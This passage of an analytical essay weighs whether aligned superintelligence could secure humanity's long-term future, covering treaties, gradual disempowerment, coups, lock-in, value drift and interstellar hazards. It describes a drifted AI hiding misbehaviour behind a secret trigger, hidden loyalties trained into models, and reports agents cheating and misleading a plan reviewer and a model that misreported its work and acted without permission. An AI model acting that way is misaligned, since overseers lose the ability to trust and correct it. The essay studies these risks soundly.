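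The enforcer itself might be faulty. One party could secretly sabotage the joint training, and reading a system's weights doesn't reveal everything it will do. Any tool for checking the system also needs checking. *Freeing Thucydides* replies that the parties don't need certainty, only a deal that looks better than the alternative. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman gives a reason to think rivals could agree on the facts. If each trained its own AI purely to make accurate predictions, and used the same methods to find out what the AI believed, the answers should match, much as scientists of different religions agree about the age of the dinosaurs. That would help settle whether someone had broken a treaty, provided there was evidence to go on.

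This reply is good enough for governments choosing between a deal and a war, but an absorbing state requires more. Most governments would probably accept a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that the enforcer failed catastrophically, but that risk is far too high for lasting security.

AI could also let one country overtake another within months, which makes promises even harder to trust. *Freeing Thucydides* argues that higher stakes also increase the pressure to negotiate. A commenter on the post objects that governments may find the uncertainty intolerable and go to war first. Neither shows whether trust in AI would grow faster than fear.

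A common enforcer with a monopoly on force would itself be a singleton, as the post acknowledges. Unlike a conquering power, it would follow instructions written by several parties. In the treaty-following version, the countries would instead keep their own weapons. The many-power version of the secure state therefore covers a range of arrangements, the most stable of which are also the most centralised.

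### Losing influence without a takeover

Even if no AI rebels, competition between many powers can be dangerous. Bostrom and colleagues warn that developers racing to be first may spend too little on safety, and that countries may drop protections that put them at a disadvantage. A war with weapons designed by superintelligence could be far worse than a nuclear war.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how competition could cause an existential catastrophe without war or takeover. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well today largely because neither can function without them. About 60% of American output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Citizens tend to have less influence in states funded by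 oil instead of taxes.

AI could gradually remove this dependence. A company that insists on human decisions falls behind one that doesn't, and a country that relies on human soldiers and officials falls behind its rivals. People might become richer for a while but lose their say in what the economy produces and what governments do. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy until they could no longer afford to live. Kulveit and colleagues believe that aligning individual AI systems isn't enough, because all of this might happen even if each system follows its instructions.

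The obvious remedies can shift the problem rather than solve it. If governments tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, people will depend on a state that no longer depends on them. If only some countries limit AI, the most powerful economies may end up in the countries whose people have the least influence. Kulveit and colleagues regard such limits mostly as stopgaps and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

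Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, replies that the scenario includes feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows them down. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, so a society is unlikely to slide into catastrophe without serious opposition. This is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline. But Kulveit and colleagues consider why people might fail to coordinate, and answer that AI could help governments predict and suppress protest. Resistance would have to succeed before AI gives governments that power. Jedlička also expects major conflict, which is worrying in a world of rival armed powers.

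In a Dwarkesh Podcast interview that predates the paper, Shulman argued that personal weakness need not matter if alignment works. Most people today couldn't defend themselves against an army, but legal institutions protect them. In future, each person could have an AI lawyer, financial adviser and political guide that explained the options and acted on their wishes, much as a president can direct science policy without understanding the science. Kulveit and colleagues also propose such delegates. Legal institutions are the weak point of this arrangement because the people who run them today would no longer be necessary, and even a loyal AI lawyer would be of little use if the state ignored the courts.

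The most promising reply comes from another commenter on *Freeing Thucydides*, who points out that the scenario assumes continuing competition. If countries could make binding agreements, they could all keep people in important roles without falling behind each other. This is the international coordination that Kulveit and colleagues say their remedies need. But a treaty that covered only weapons would not limit economic and cultural competition. To prevent gradual disempowerment, the enforcer would have to regulate much more of life, which would bring it closer to being a world government.

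A conquering singleton would have no rivals forcing it to replace people, but it also wouldn't need people. The part of the argument about states that no longer depend on their citizens therefore applies to it even more strongly.

### Aligned to whom

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) argues that the focus on controlling AI has obscured an older political problem, which is "who controls those who control the AI". Throughout history the rich and powerful have needed other people's work. If machines can produce everything the elite wants, and defend it too, the elite loses its reason to support public education, welfare or democracy. It might eventually see no reason for everyone else to exist. Carvalho presents this as an unlikely extreme, but concludes that rule by an AI-backed oligarchy or tyrant may be little better than a catastrophe caused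 by AI itself.

A small group might also seize power suddenly. A head of state could replace soldiers with AI systems that obey no one else, or the head of an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into models that governments then adopt. Past coups needed many human accomplices, any of whom could refuse. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 post by Tom Davidson and colleagues, adds that such an attempt would make it easier for a misaligned AI to take over. The plotters would have to trust their AI with the use of force and could not easily use people to control it.

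AI would also make such a regime harder to end. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years, and that many other regimes have fallen to coups or revolutions. A singleton would have no foreign enemies, and its AI soldiers wouldn't mutiny. A ruler's death would matter less if medicine could prevent ageing or an AI could carry on the ruler's policies. By one estimate, ending ageing alone would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years, so the absence of foreign enemies and disloyal soldiers would probably matter more.

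The state diagram therefore needs a fourth state, "bad lock-in", in which superintelligence reliably serves a few people who rule badly and cannot be removed. This outcome fell under "lost" in the three-state chain. But an estimate of q, the chance that the transition goes well, is too high if it covers only whether the AI obeys its makers. Suppose the chance of alignment in this narrow sense is 0.8, and a small group captures one aligned system in ten. The chance of good security then falls from 0.727 to 0.72 × 0.01/0.011, or 0.655. The chance of bad lock-in is the difference, 0.073, while the chances of a misaligned transition and of an earlier catastrophe stay the same.

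How much this matters depends on what life under such a regime would be like. If it were worth nothing, capture would reduce the value of the long-run future by 10%. If it were as bad as good security is good, and lasted as long, the reduction would be 20%. If it were nine times as bad, it would cancel out the value of good security.

Some regimes might be much milder. Bostrom and colleagues point out that in an extremely rich world, 0.1% of one country's output could give everybody an excellent life. A selfish ruler with a little generosity might then leave most people comfortable. But nothing would guarantee this, since the ruler would also have the power to be cruel.

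Bad lock-in might also be temporary. If these regimes always collapsed and returned humanity to the perils state, the probability of eventually reaching good security would rise to 0.706, but people might have to endure the regime for many centuries first.

### How much central control is worth

More central control leaves fewer rivals who could cause a catastrophe, but it makes a bad controller more harmful. To compare the two dangers, suppose that a singleton faces a hazard of 1 in 1 million a year from everything except rivals, and that a captured singleton lasts as long as a good one. Assume that a world of many powers faces the same hazard plus a further hazard from rivalry, but that no small group can capture it. The table shows how high the yearly hazard from rivalry can be before the singleton becomes the better choice.

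| Chance that a small group captures the singleton | If bad lock-in is worth nothing | If it is as bad as good security is good |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 9 million | 1 in 4 million |
| 30% | 1 in 2.3 million | 1 in 670,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 1 million | No limit |

These are demanding standards for a world of many powers. Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war alone at about 1 in 100,000 a year. If rivalry continued to carry that much risk, the singleton would be better unless its chance of capture exceeded 91% in the middle column or 45% in the last. The choice therefore depends heavily on whether a permanent tyranny is worthless or worse than nothing.

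The case for centralising power also depends on the other premises, because it is strong only if the resulting world would be extremely safe in every other respect. If the hazard from everything except rivals were 1 in 1,000 a year, removing a rivalry hazard of 1 in 100,000 a year would hardly lengthen the future, and a 1% chance of capture would be enough to make the singleton the worse choice.

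The comparison is too favorable to the many-power world in one respect, because having several parties to a treaty doesn't protect people who had no part in writing it. *Freeing Thucydides* notes that if the AI systems negotiating a treaty are loyal to political leaders rather than to their countries, the leaders could divide the world among themselves and make the arrangement permanent.

In another way, the comparison is too harsh on central control, because a monopoly on force need not bring control over everything else. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that an institution could resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection, so it could prevent a revolution but still obey an election. Bostrom and colleagues add that most people would rather have guaranteed power over their own lives than a 10% chance of ruling ten people and a 90%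 chance of having no power. Given that preference, a singleton should guarantee each person some control over their own life. Whoever built it would have to include that guarantee from the start, because nobody could force the singleton to add it later.

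## Third premise: alignment lasts

A guarantee built into a superintelligence protects people only as long as the system keeps to it. Value drift is a gradual or sudden change in the aims of an AI system, an institution or their successors. If a guardian that controlled the world's weapons drifted far enough, it would become a danger itself, and nobody else could stop it. The third premise is that such drift never happens, or happens so rarely that it adds almost nothing to ε.

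Bostrom argued in 2003 that an agent with a clear goal will refuse to adopt a different one, but this rules out only deliberate changes of goal. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Shulman, makes the fullest case that an institution could also prevent accidental changes.

### Storing aims and carrying them out

The argument begins with data storage. If random damage strikes each copy of a file independently, and a machine regularly restores the version that most copies agree on, the chance of losing the original falls exponentially with the number of copies. If each copy has a 1% chance of going wrong between checks, the majority will be wrong about once in 3,400 checks with three copies, once in 100,000 with five, and once in 82 million with nine. Engineers can also protect calculations by running every step on several machines and passing on the most common answer. The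 number of machines needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a calculation of 10^30 steps needs just twice as many machines per step as one of 10^15. Keeping copies in distant places also protects against fires and earthquakes, so the remaining threats are worldwide catastrophes and deliberate attacks.

The institution could store a mind, which would be much richer than a written constitution because it could answer questions about new situations. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a new technology, for example. The stored mind might be an emulation of a human brain, or an AI that had spent a long time discussing unusual cases with the people whose wishes it represents. The institution's aims could be as narrow as a ban on certain weapons or as broad as doing whatever a particular group would have wanted.

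Other AI systems would then carry out these aims. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, this would probably require only a fairly simple version of alignment. Human-level systems would be enough, and they could be slow and expensive, because a dominant institution could ban less careful competitors. Their aims could even be slightly wrong. For example, a system that enforces a weapons ban doesn't have to judge every borderline case as its makers would, as long as it stops all the flagrant violations.

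But these systems have to learn in order to act well, and learning might change them. The institution could therefore frequently reset most of them to a tested state, and use fresher copies to supervise the few that need long experience. For an important decision, it could start up several copies of the original mind, give each a different account of the situation, and let them argue. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution, instead of leaving the job to the Supreme Court. The last step is to keep outsiders from interfering, which requires the kind of dominance described in the second premise.

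### What the argument claims

According to *AGI and Lock-in*, if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could pursue its aims for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider the steps about storage and dominance solid, but are less certain about alignment and drift. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but have no argument that rules out every source of drift. They think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate internal drift in practice.

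They are most confident that stability could last for millions of years on Earth, because an institution could stop all change if necessary. Leaving aside a possible encounter with aliens, they think it is more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, and that the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20%.

These figures are about whether people could build something so durable, and are little evidence of whether anyone will. Finnveden and his co-authors do not argue that the distant future depends heavily on choices people make now. It might not if almost nobody would want an institution that its own founders could never change, or if most people would arrive at similar ideals after enough reflection. They also do not argue that stability would require all these precautions, since it might come about by itself once no major technologies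 were left to invent and people had stopped dying of old age.

The same backups and supervisors would serve a tyranny equally well, so the argument supports bad lock-in as much as good security. The argument also depends on testers being at least as capable as the system they test, so that they can recognise any clue it could use to detect the test. Humans would not meet this condition when testing the first superintelligence. If that system turned out to be aligned, its copies could test later systems of the same ability.

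MacAskill's essay adds ways for aims to persist without a central institution. People could edit their own minds to make a belief unshakeable, and design their successors, whether digital or biological, to share their views. A dictator whose subjects all sincerely approved would not need to watch them. Forethought's essay estimates that this century will remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future will be, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. That is a large share for one century, but even a leading advocate of lasting effects therefore expects about two-thirds of the variance to remain.

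### How learning could change a system's aims

Human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and a new experience can alter any of these. If an AI's values are similar, an update that teaches it a new skill might also slightly change what it cares about. Its aims would then be harder to preserve than if they were in a separate part of the program that the institution could back up.

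The words that describe an aim can also change meaning. A system that protects "people" will have to decide whether the word covers an emulated brain, or descendants whose biology is very different from ours. If its concept of a person changes, its aim changes too, even though the stored words are intact. Error correction can't prevent this, because it repairs faulty processing, and here the system has processed new information correctly.

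*AGI and Lock-in* proposes three signs of drift. The system's wishes may plainly contradict the original statement of its values. After hearing a fair summary of the new reasoning, an earlier, less informed version may be sure that the reasoning breaks a rule that was never to be broken. Or the system's conclusions may depend on an irrelevant factor, such as the order in which it heard the arguments. If an idea repeatedly produces these signs, a cautious institution could keep its systems from encountering it. In the extreme, the institution could halt philosophy, or stop all technological and social change. That would remove most reasons for drift, but the institution might then be unable to leave the Earth before the Sun makes it uninhabitable.

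Tests may also miss a system that has drifted and is hiding it. For example, the system could misbehave only after seeing the two prime factors of some enormous number. Testers could never present the factors because they couldn't find them, but the system could check them with a single multiplication. The remedies are to supervise a system closely in unprecedented situations and to read its internal computations, which might reveal that it is looking for such a signal. Some of these precautions could be morally wrong. Repeatedly resetting a human mind and testing it under stress would cause serious harm, and doing so to an AI that has feelings may too.

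### Copies that make the same mistake

The calculation above holds only if the nine copies fail independently. Random damage to hardware usually fits this assumption, but errors of judgement often don't. Identical copies of a mind have the same blind spots, so an argument that misleads one will probably mislead the others.

Suppose again that each copy goes wrong 1% of the time, but that one in a hundred of these failures has a cause that affects all copies at once. Such a failure happens once in 10,000 checks, however many copies there are. The nine copies that would have failed once in 82 million checks now fail about once in 10,000.

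Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman recognise this limit. They recommend majority votes against drift that is effectively random, and suggest giving the voters slightly different backgrounds. For systematic drift they rely on resets and on supervisors that see less of the troublesome material. The institution could also use minds with quite different designs, which would share fewer mistakes. But it would then have to align several kinds of mind and decide which to believe when they disagreed.

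### A long line of successors

Backups and resets can keep an existing system as it is. But if people or the system itself build a more capable version, that version has to be aligned too. Suppose each replacement has a 0.1% chance of failing catastrophically. The chance that none has failed is 99% after ten generations, 90% after a hundred, 37% after a thousand and 0.005% after ten thousand. The yearly hazard is 1 in 1,000 if a new generation arrives every year, and 1 in a million if one arrives every thousand years.

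Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, offer a general argument that such risks will add up. They divide the ways in which humanity could survive AI for a few thousand years into four:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Powerful AI systems have aims that give them no reason to destroy humanity.
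- People reliably detect and disable the systems that do have such aims.

If each of these has a 50% chance of working when the previous ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 6.25%.

They particularly doubt that anyone could keep detecting and disabling dangerous systems for thousands of years. Every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a supervisor, a shutdown switch or a piece of monitoring code. More capable AI can improve the safeguards, but it also creates new dangers, and sometimes the dangers will outpace the safeguards. If one such period occurred every decade and carried a 0.1% risk, humanity would have a 61% chance of surviving 5,000 years. AI development also has no natural stopping point. As long as the present systems are safe, developers will be tempted to give up a little control for a lot more power.

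An aligned superintelligence belongs in the third category, so the objection to supervising hostile systems does not apply to it directly. But Cappelen and colleagues add that fallible safeguards are a problem for any attempt to ensure alignment. That includes a guardian's attempt to check its own successors.

One reply is that a guardian without rivals can choose how many successors to build, because the temptation to keep building them comes largely from competition. If the guardian needed only twenty more generations to be good enough for its task and then stopped, a 0.1% risk in each generation would add up to about 2%. But the guardian would have to be right that nothing in the future would require a better version.

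Another reply is that the guardian could become better at making successors. If the chance of failure started at 0.1% and fell by a tenth with each generation, the chances would never add up to more than 1%. Forethought's essay describes a similar process as "lock-in escape velocity". A government that is secure for ten years uses that time to secure the next twenty, then uses those to secure the next forty, and so on. If every stage carried the same 1% chance of failure, 27 stages would cover more than a billion years, and the chance of getting through all of them would be 76%. Failure would still be certain eventually, but it would probably come extremely late.

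This is the best answer to the claim that small risks must accumulate, because it doesn't require perfect safety or an end to progress. But each stage must prepare for one twice as long at no greater risk, and there is no record of any institution doing that for more than a few stages. MacAskill suggests that America's founders may have started such a process, since some of their values have lasted for 250 years and might shape a superintelligence. If the first stage lasted ten years, 250 years would cover between four and five stages.

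A 0.1% failure chance can mean two things. It may be an independent risk in each generation, in which case the calculation above is right. Or it may be the chance that the whole method is unsound, with no risk of failure if the method is sound. Humanity would then have a 99.9% chance of getting through any number of generations. Real uncertainty about alignment is probably a mixture of the two.

### Drift by competition

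The mix of aims in a population of AI systems can change even if no individual system changes its aims, because some systems may multiply faster than others. If one system in a million had aims that made its kind grow 1% a year faster than the rest, that kind would make up half the population after about 1,400 years.

Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, sees competition as the source of change most likely to outlast advanced AI. In *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, he writes that technology could remove most of the obstacles that stopped past rulers from keeping their societies unchanged forever, but rival societies could still attack one another.

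Karnofsky describes three kinds of long-run future. Governments might lock in whatever they choose. Competition might fill the galaxy with the hardest-working and most aggressive beings, an outcome that is predictable even though nobody chose it. Or the future might remain open, perhaps because people deliberately protected its diversity. The competitive future would make the third premise false, because the aims that spread would be those that help their holders win. A singleton or an enforceable treaty could prevent this, so on this point the third premise depends on the second premise.

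He also considers lock-in one of the two weakest points of his larger argument, and is "far from confident" in his reasoning about it. He takes it seriously partly because an open society keeps getting new chances to lock itself in, while a few years under a government that wants lock-in could be enough to make it permanent. *AGI and Lock-in* makes much the same point. Any chain with an absorbing state behaves this way, so the reasoning is sound if permanent states exist. But it isn't evidence that they exist, or that society will end up in a good one.

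### Why people might want aims to change

A method that prevents all drift would also prevent moral progress. Suppose that the leaders of a slave-owning country in 1750 had stored copies of their minds as the final judges of its laws. Two centuries later, those copies might well have condemned the abolition of slavery as a betrayal of the country's values. A fair summary of the reasoning for abolition might not have persuaded them, and that failure to persuade is one of the proposed signs of drift.

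The physicist Max Planck thought that science usually advances because older scientists die and younger ones hold better views. MacAskill also worries that, if moral progress works in a similar way, people who choose the values of all their successors may unintentionally end it.

However, any process that lets people correct the guardian's aims, such as an election, also lets them make those aims worse. An institution that obeys votes will obey a vote that a faction has manipulated. For humanity to have a good chance of lasting a million years, changes made through these processes must cause a catastrophe much less than once in a million years on average.

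Locking in very little would reduce the chance of making a mistake permanent. Few people would ever have reason to regret a permanent ban on weapons that could end civilisation, for example. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that an institution can also begin with enough stability for a few decades and add more over hundreds of years, as people become surer of what they want. This lowers the chance of locking in a mistake, but the yearly risk of catastrophe stays higher in the meantime. If that risk were 1 in 10,000, 500 years of reflection would carry about a 5% chance of catastrophe. That risk could be well worth taking if the alternative was a large chance of making a serious error permanent.

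### Three million trials

Even if a system's makers got its failure rate low enough, they would find it hard to confirm this. If the chance of failure in each trial is p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To show with 95% confidence that p is below one in a million, testers need enough trials that this chance would be at most 5% if p were one in a million. That takes about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one trial fails. For a rate of one in a billion, they would need about three billion trials without a failure.

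If each trial meant watching one generation of AI for a year, and the trials ran one after another, the test would take three million years. Simulations could run many copies at once, but they would count in full only if the simulated situations were as varied as real ones and the system couldn't tell they were simulated. Three million variations on the same few situations would provide much less evidence than three million independent trials. Changing the system might also mean restarting the test.

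Combining two safeguards doesn't by itself reduce the number of trials needed to show a one-in-a-million failure rate. If each safeguard fails once in a thousand times, and independently, both fail together once in a million. It takes only about 3,000 flawless trials to show that one safeguard fails no more than once in a thousand times. But the testers also have to show that nothing defeats both at once, which again takes about three million trials if they rely on trials alone.

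Understanding how a system works can replace many trials. Engineers trust a new bridge without testing millions of copies because they know how steel behaves and what loads to expect. The equivalent for AI would be a theory of how training produces goals, and tools for identifying those goals in a trained system. Finnveden and his co-authors expect that many copies of a human-level AI could one day study every component of a large neural network. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for it could develop highly transparent AI. Supervisors might then notice that a system's goals had changed without reading the argument that changed them, which would protect the supervisors from being swayed by it.

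Mathematical proof can cover situations that nobody has tested. The error rates for stored copies, for example, are derived mathematically and are reliable as long as the copies fail independently. A proof that an AI will stay aligned would need a definition of "aligned" precise enough to reason about, and that definition could be wrong.

Any such argument might contain a mistake. If there is a 1% chance that it does, and the failure rate in that case is 1 in 1,000, the overall chance of failure in the first trial is at least 1 in 100,000, even if the argument implies a much lower rate. Confidence in a failure rate of one in a million would therefore have to come from several kinds of evidence that could not all be wrong for the same reason.

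### Alignment research in 2026

The hope for ever safer successors depends on AI systems doing alignment research, which they have begun to do. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes teams of agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agents tried to reduce ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They repeatedly proposed a training method, tested it and saw its score, for up to 48 hours.

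For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a test that the agents had never seen, and the selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures for which the researchers made proposals. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while the humans closed 20%. However, the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and each of the agents' winning methods was the best of about 150.

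Two experiments are closer to the problem of aligning successors. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on a test of alignment, against 72% for the model that Anthropic released after its full training. In Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Anthropic reports that the agents' best result scored 0.97, where 1 means matching a strong model trained on correct answers, at a cost of about $18,000.

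So a weaker system can already do useful work on aligning a somewhat stronger one, at least when it can measure success. The results don't extend to failures that nobody knows how to measure. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, which would be a small-scale test of the third premise. They think alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because the more serious failures may appear only in work that takes days.

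The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these cases were minor, such as rerunning an unchanged method in the hope of getting a better score by chance, and a monitor caught them. But some agents tried to mislead the reviewer that had to approve their plans, which would be a serious problem for a guardian that checks its successors. There was also evidence that copies think alike. In the work on sycophancy, 98% of the methods used the same basic technique, but the agents shared a literature survey and could read each other's results, which would make their methods more similar anyway.

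For now, AI models are better at improving a score than at judging which safety research deserves attention. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, and most models did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time. Baig and colleagues think future models could close this gap, and the best model already reached 69% on pairs that addressed different research questions.

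A more capable model can be less aligned than its predecessor. In September 2026, OpenAI abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks by itself, after it fell short in alignment tests. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had or had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission. In Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, describes a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and making it persistent.

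The tests caught the problem, and OpenAI acted on the results. A long line of successors could survive many such setbacks if the checks were good enough, but the checks would have to work on systems far better at hiding their faults. If one generation in ten became dangerous and the checks missed one in a hundred of these, the failure rate would be 0.1% per generation, which is too high over thousands of generations.

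## Fourth premise: no new or unknown danger takes over

Even if a superintelligence removed every danger known today, held its rivals in check and kept its aims, something new could still destroy humanity. The fourth premise rules this out. Its defenders often appeal to space travel, because a civilisation with settlements around many stars seems almost impossible to wipe out.

### When distance protects

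Distance protects against local disasters. An asteroid or a nuclear war threatens one planet, and an exploding star threatens only the systems near it. Suppose that each of ten settlements has a 10% chance of dying out in any century, that they fail independently, and that survivors resettle the empty places before the next century begins. The chance that all ten die out in the same century is then 1 in 10 billion. Over a billion years, or 10 million centuries, that adds up to a risk of only 1 in 1,000.

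Any fixed number of settlements would eventually all fail at the same time. *Indefinite survival through backup copies* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2012) shows that the number only has to grow with the logarithm of time to leave some chance of surviving for ever. If each settlement had a 10% risk of failing per century, people would have to add slightly more than one settlement each time their civilisation became ten times as old. The risk of losing every settlement at once, added up over all future centuries, would then be finite, even if no single settlement ever became safer.

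### When one settlement can destroy the rest

Jordan Stone (2025) argues in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* that some disasters could start in one star system and spread to all the others. Distance gives little protection against them, and every new settlement is another place where one could begin. Someone might cause one by accident or deliberately, for instance to end suffering on a vast scale.

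Suppose 100,000 star systems govern themselves, and each has a 1 in a billion chance a year of triggering a disaster that destroys them all. The total hazard is 1 in 10,000 a year, so the civilisation lasts about 10,000 years on average. The total would fall to 1 in a billion a year only if each system's chance were 1 in 100 trillion.

In a comment on Stone's post, Ord combines both kinds of danger in a simple model. Each planet has a 10% chance per century of destroying itself and a 1 in a million chance of destroying everyone. If any planet survives, its people can resettle the rest.

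| Settled planets | Chance of losing everything in a century |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 1% |
| 6 | 7 in a million |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 million | 63% |

Ord picked these numbers arbitrarily, so six planets is not necessarily the right number. But with other numbers too, the first few settlements can make civilisation much safer while later ones make it less safe. Ord also suspects that the number of independent governments matters more than the number of people, because a well-governed system need not be as reckless as its worst citizen.

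Expansion might not make the future more valuable. In the example above, 100,000 systems last 10,000 years on average, which adds up to a billion years of civilisation across all the systems. A single system with the same chance of triggering a disaster, and no other dangers, would also last a billion years on average. The total stays the same however fast the number of systems grows, because each new system raises the hazard in proportion to the value it adds. Cubic growth, which made survival much more valuable in Muñoz Morán's results, would then add no value.

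### Machines and strange matter

Self-replicating machines require the least new physics. A space probe could build copies of itself from whatever material it found, and the copies could carry weapons and attack any sign of civilisation. Stone considers such machines certainly possible and gives a 75% chance that they could destroy a galactic civilisation, because they could study its defences and redesign themselves. Finnveden, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, replied that a long-range attack must concentrate a lot of energy on a small target, which can dodge by moving unpredictably. An advanced civilisation could also watch for such machines and destroy them early. In a sequel, *What to do in a vulnerable universe* (2026), Stone moves closer to this view and expects physics to favour defenders, unless the machines first have time to multiply in uninhabited space.

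Strange matter is much more speculative. When something crushes atoms beyond a certain density, their protons and neutrons may dissolve into quarks and form a new kind of matter. If this matter is more stable than ordinary matter, a droplet could convert everything it touched and throw off more droplets. Stone guesses that there is a 20% chance this is possible, and suggests that an advanced civilisation might be able to repel the droplets.

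### Vacuum decay

Nobody knows of any defence against vacuum decay. In physics, a vacuum is a state in which the fields that fill space have minimum energy. The vacuum around us may only be a local minimum, like a hollow in a hillside where a ball can rest above lower ground. A small bubble of a lower-energy vacuum would collapse, because its surface takes energy to form. A bubble above a critical size would grow at almost the speed of light and destroy every atom in its path, with practically no warning.

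Such a bubble could form by chance. Quanta Magazine's *Vacuum of Space to Decay Sooner Than Expected (but Still Not Soon)* (2024) reports that this may happen 10,000 times sooner than physicists had thought, but that is still so far off that it hardly affects ε. Someone triggering the decay, however, could affect ε.

Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025), in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, contacted 105 physicists and received 20 replies. Respondents gave an average probability of 45.6% that the vacuum can decay at all. Seven gave 70% or more because the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, predicts it. Seven gave 10% or less, mostly because they distrust the theory at the high energies involved. The other six chose 50%, often to express that nobody knows.

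The survey's next question was whether, if the decay is possible, arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably trigger it. Eleven of the 20 respondents saw no chance of this, while five gave 90% or more. The paper reports a mean of 18.8%, but those five answers alone would bring the mean to at least 22.5%. The five argued that a sufficiently advanced civilisation can do anything the laws of physics allow. Finnveden's counterexample is a black hole of 10^100 kilograms, which the laws allow but nobody could build, because the observable universe contains only about 10^53 kilograms.

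Several of those who saw no chance argued that if anything could trigger the decay, nature would already have done it. This is convincing for ordinary collisions. Strumia (2023), in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, calculates that even the most violent cosmic-ray collisions are exponentially unlikely to trigger it. Doing so would take roughly 1,000 Higgs bosons, which are heavy, short-lived particles, overlapping in one tiny region. According to *Destroying the universe*, a 2026 post, the energy required is less than a kilojoule, but there seems to be no practical way to arrange the particles. The post also notes that nature has never produced collisions of so many particles, so the lack of a natural trigger is little evidence about an engineered one. It gives a 25% chance that an advanced civilisation could trigger vacuum decay somehow, and calls this very unlikely with only the resources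 of the solar system.

Even vacuum decay might leave survivors. A bubble of vacuum decay can't catch settlers who have a head start and are travelling at nearly the speed of light. The expansion of the universe will eventually carry distant galaxies out of each other's reach. A commenter on Stone's post expects this to isolate our group of galaxies in 100 to 150 billion years. Distance would then also protect people from vacuum decay that starts elsewhere, if anyone had survived that long.

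### How likely is any of this to be real?

Stone's post lists ten possible dangers of this kind and concludes that at least one is extremely likely to be real and able to destroy a galactic civilisation. Six of the ten depend on speculative physics: strange matter, vacuum decay, the decay of other particles, time travel, changes to the constants of nature, and contact with other universes. If the six are independent, Stone's estimates imply a 29% chance that none of them is a real threat. But Stone gives vacuum decay 50%, which is about the survey's average for whether the vacuum can decay at all. Multiplying that average by the survey's average for whether anyone could trigger the decay gives about 9%, which raises the chance that none of the six is a real threat to 53%.

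If none of these disasters is possible, adding star systems or waiting longer won't make them possible, so doubt about the laws of physics doesn't accumulate as a yearly hazard does. If there were a 25% chance that vacuum decay can be triggered, and someone were certain to trigger it if so, there would still be a 75% chance that no one ever does. In the sequel, Stone puts the probability that galactic dangers are real and could destroy such a civilisation at 20% to 70%, "depending on the day".

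### Sending the guardian first

Stone's remedy is a system of government that spreads ahead of the settlers, or at least along with them. It must be impossible to overthrow or evade. It must also know every route to a galactic disaster, see any activity that might lead to one, and have the power to stop that activity. Stone says these last conditions practically describe God, and expects only a superintelligence could meet them.

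So the argument is mainly about whether aligned superintelligence or interstellar settlement comes first, and isn't a case against aligned superintelligence itself. Finnveden expects very capable AI to exist long before people settle other stars. Stone cites a median forecast of 2248, from the website Metaculus, for the first interstellar mission with people on board. Faster ships could also overtake the early ones. Stone is less confident that people will wait, since a single expedition might start an expansion that nobody controls.

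Guardians would have to travel with the settlers, because a message takes tens of thousands of years to cross the galaxy. If the guardians in the 100,000 systems stopped all but one in 10,000 disasters, the yearly hazard would fall from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million, which is still too high for a future of a billion years.

Identical guardians might do much better. If one guardian would never let anyone trigger a disaster, its copies wouldn't either, so the risk would no longer grow with the number of systems. But copies would share any flaw and tend to make the same mistakes, which makes them poor backups for one another.

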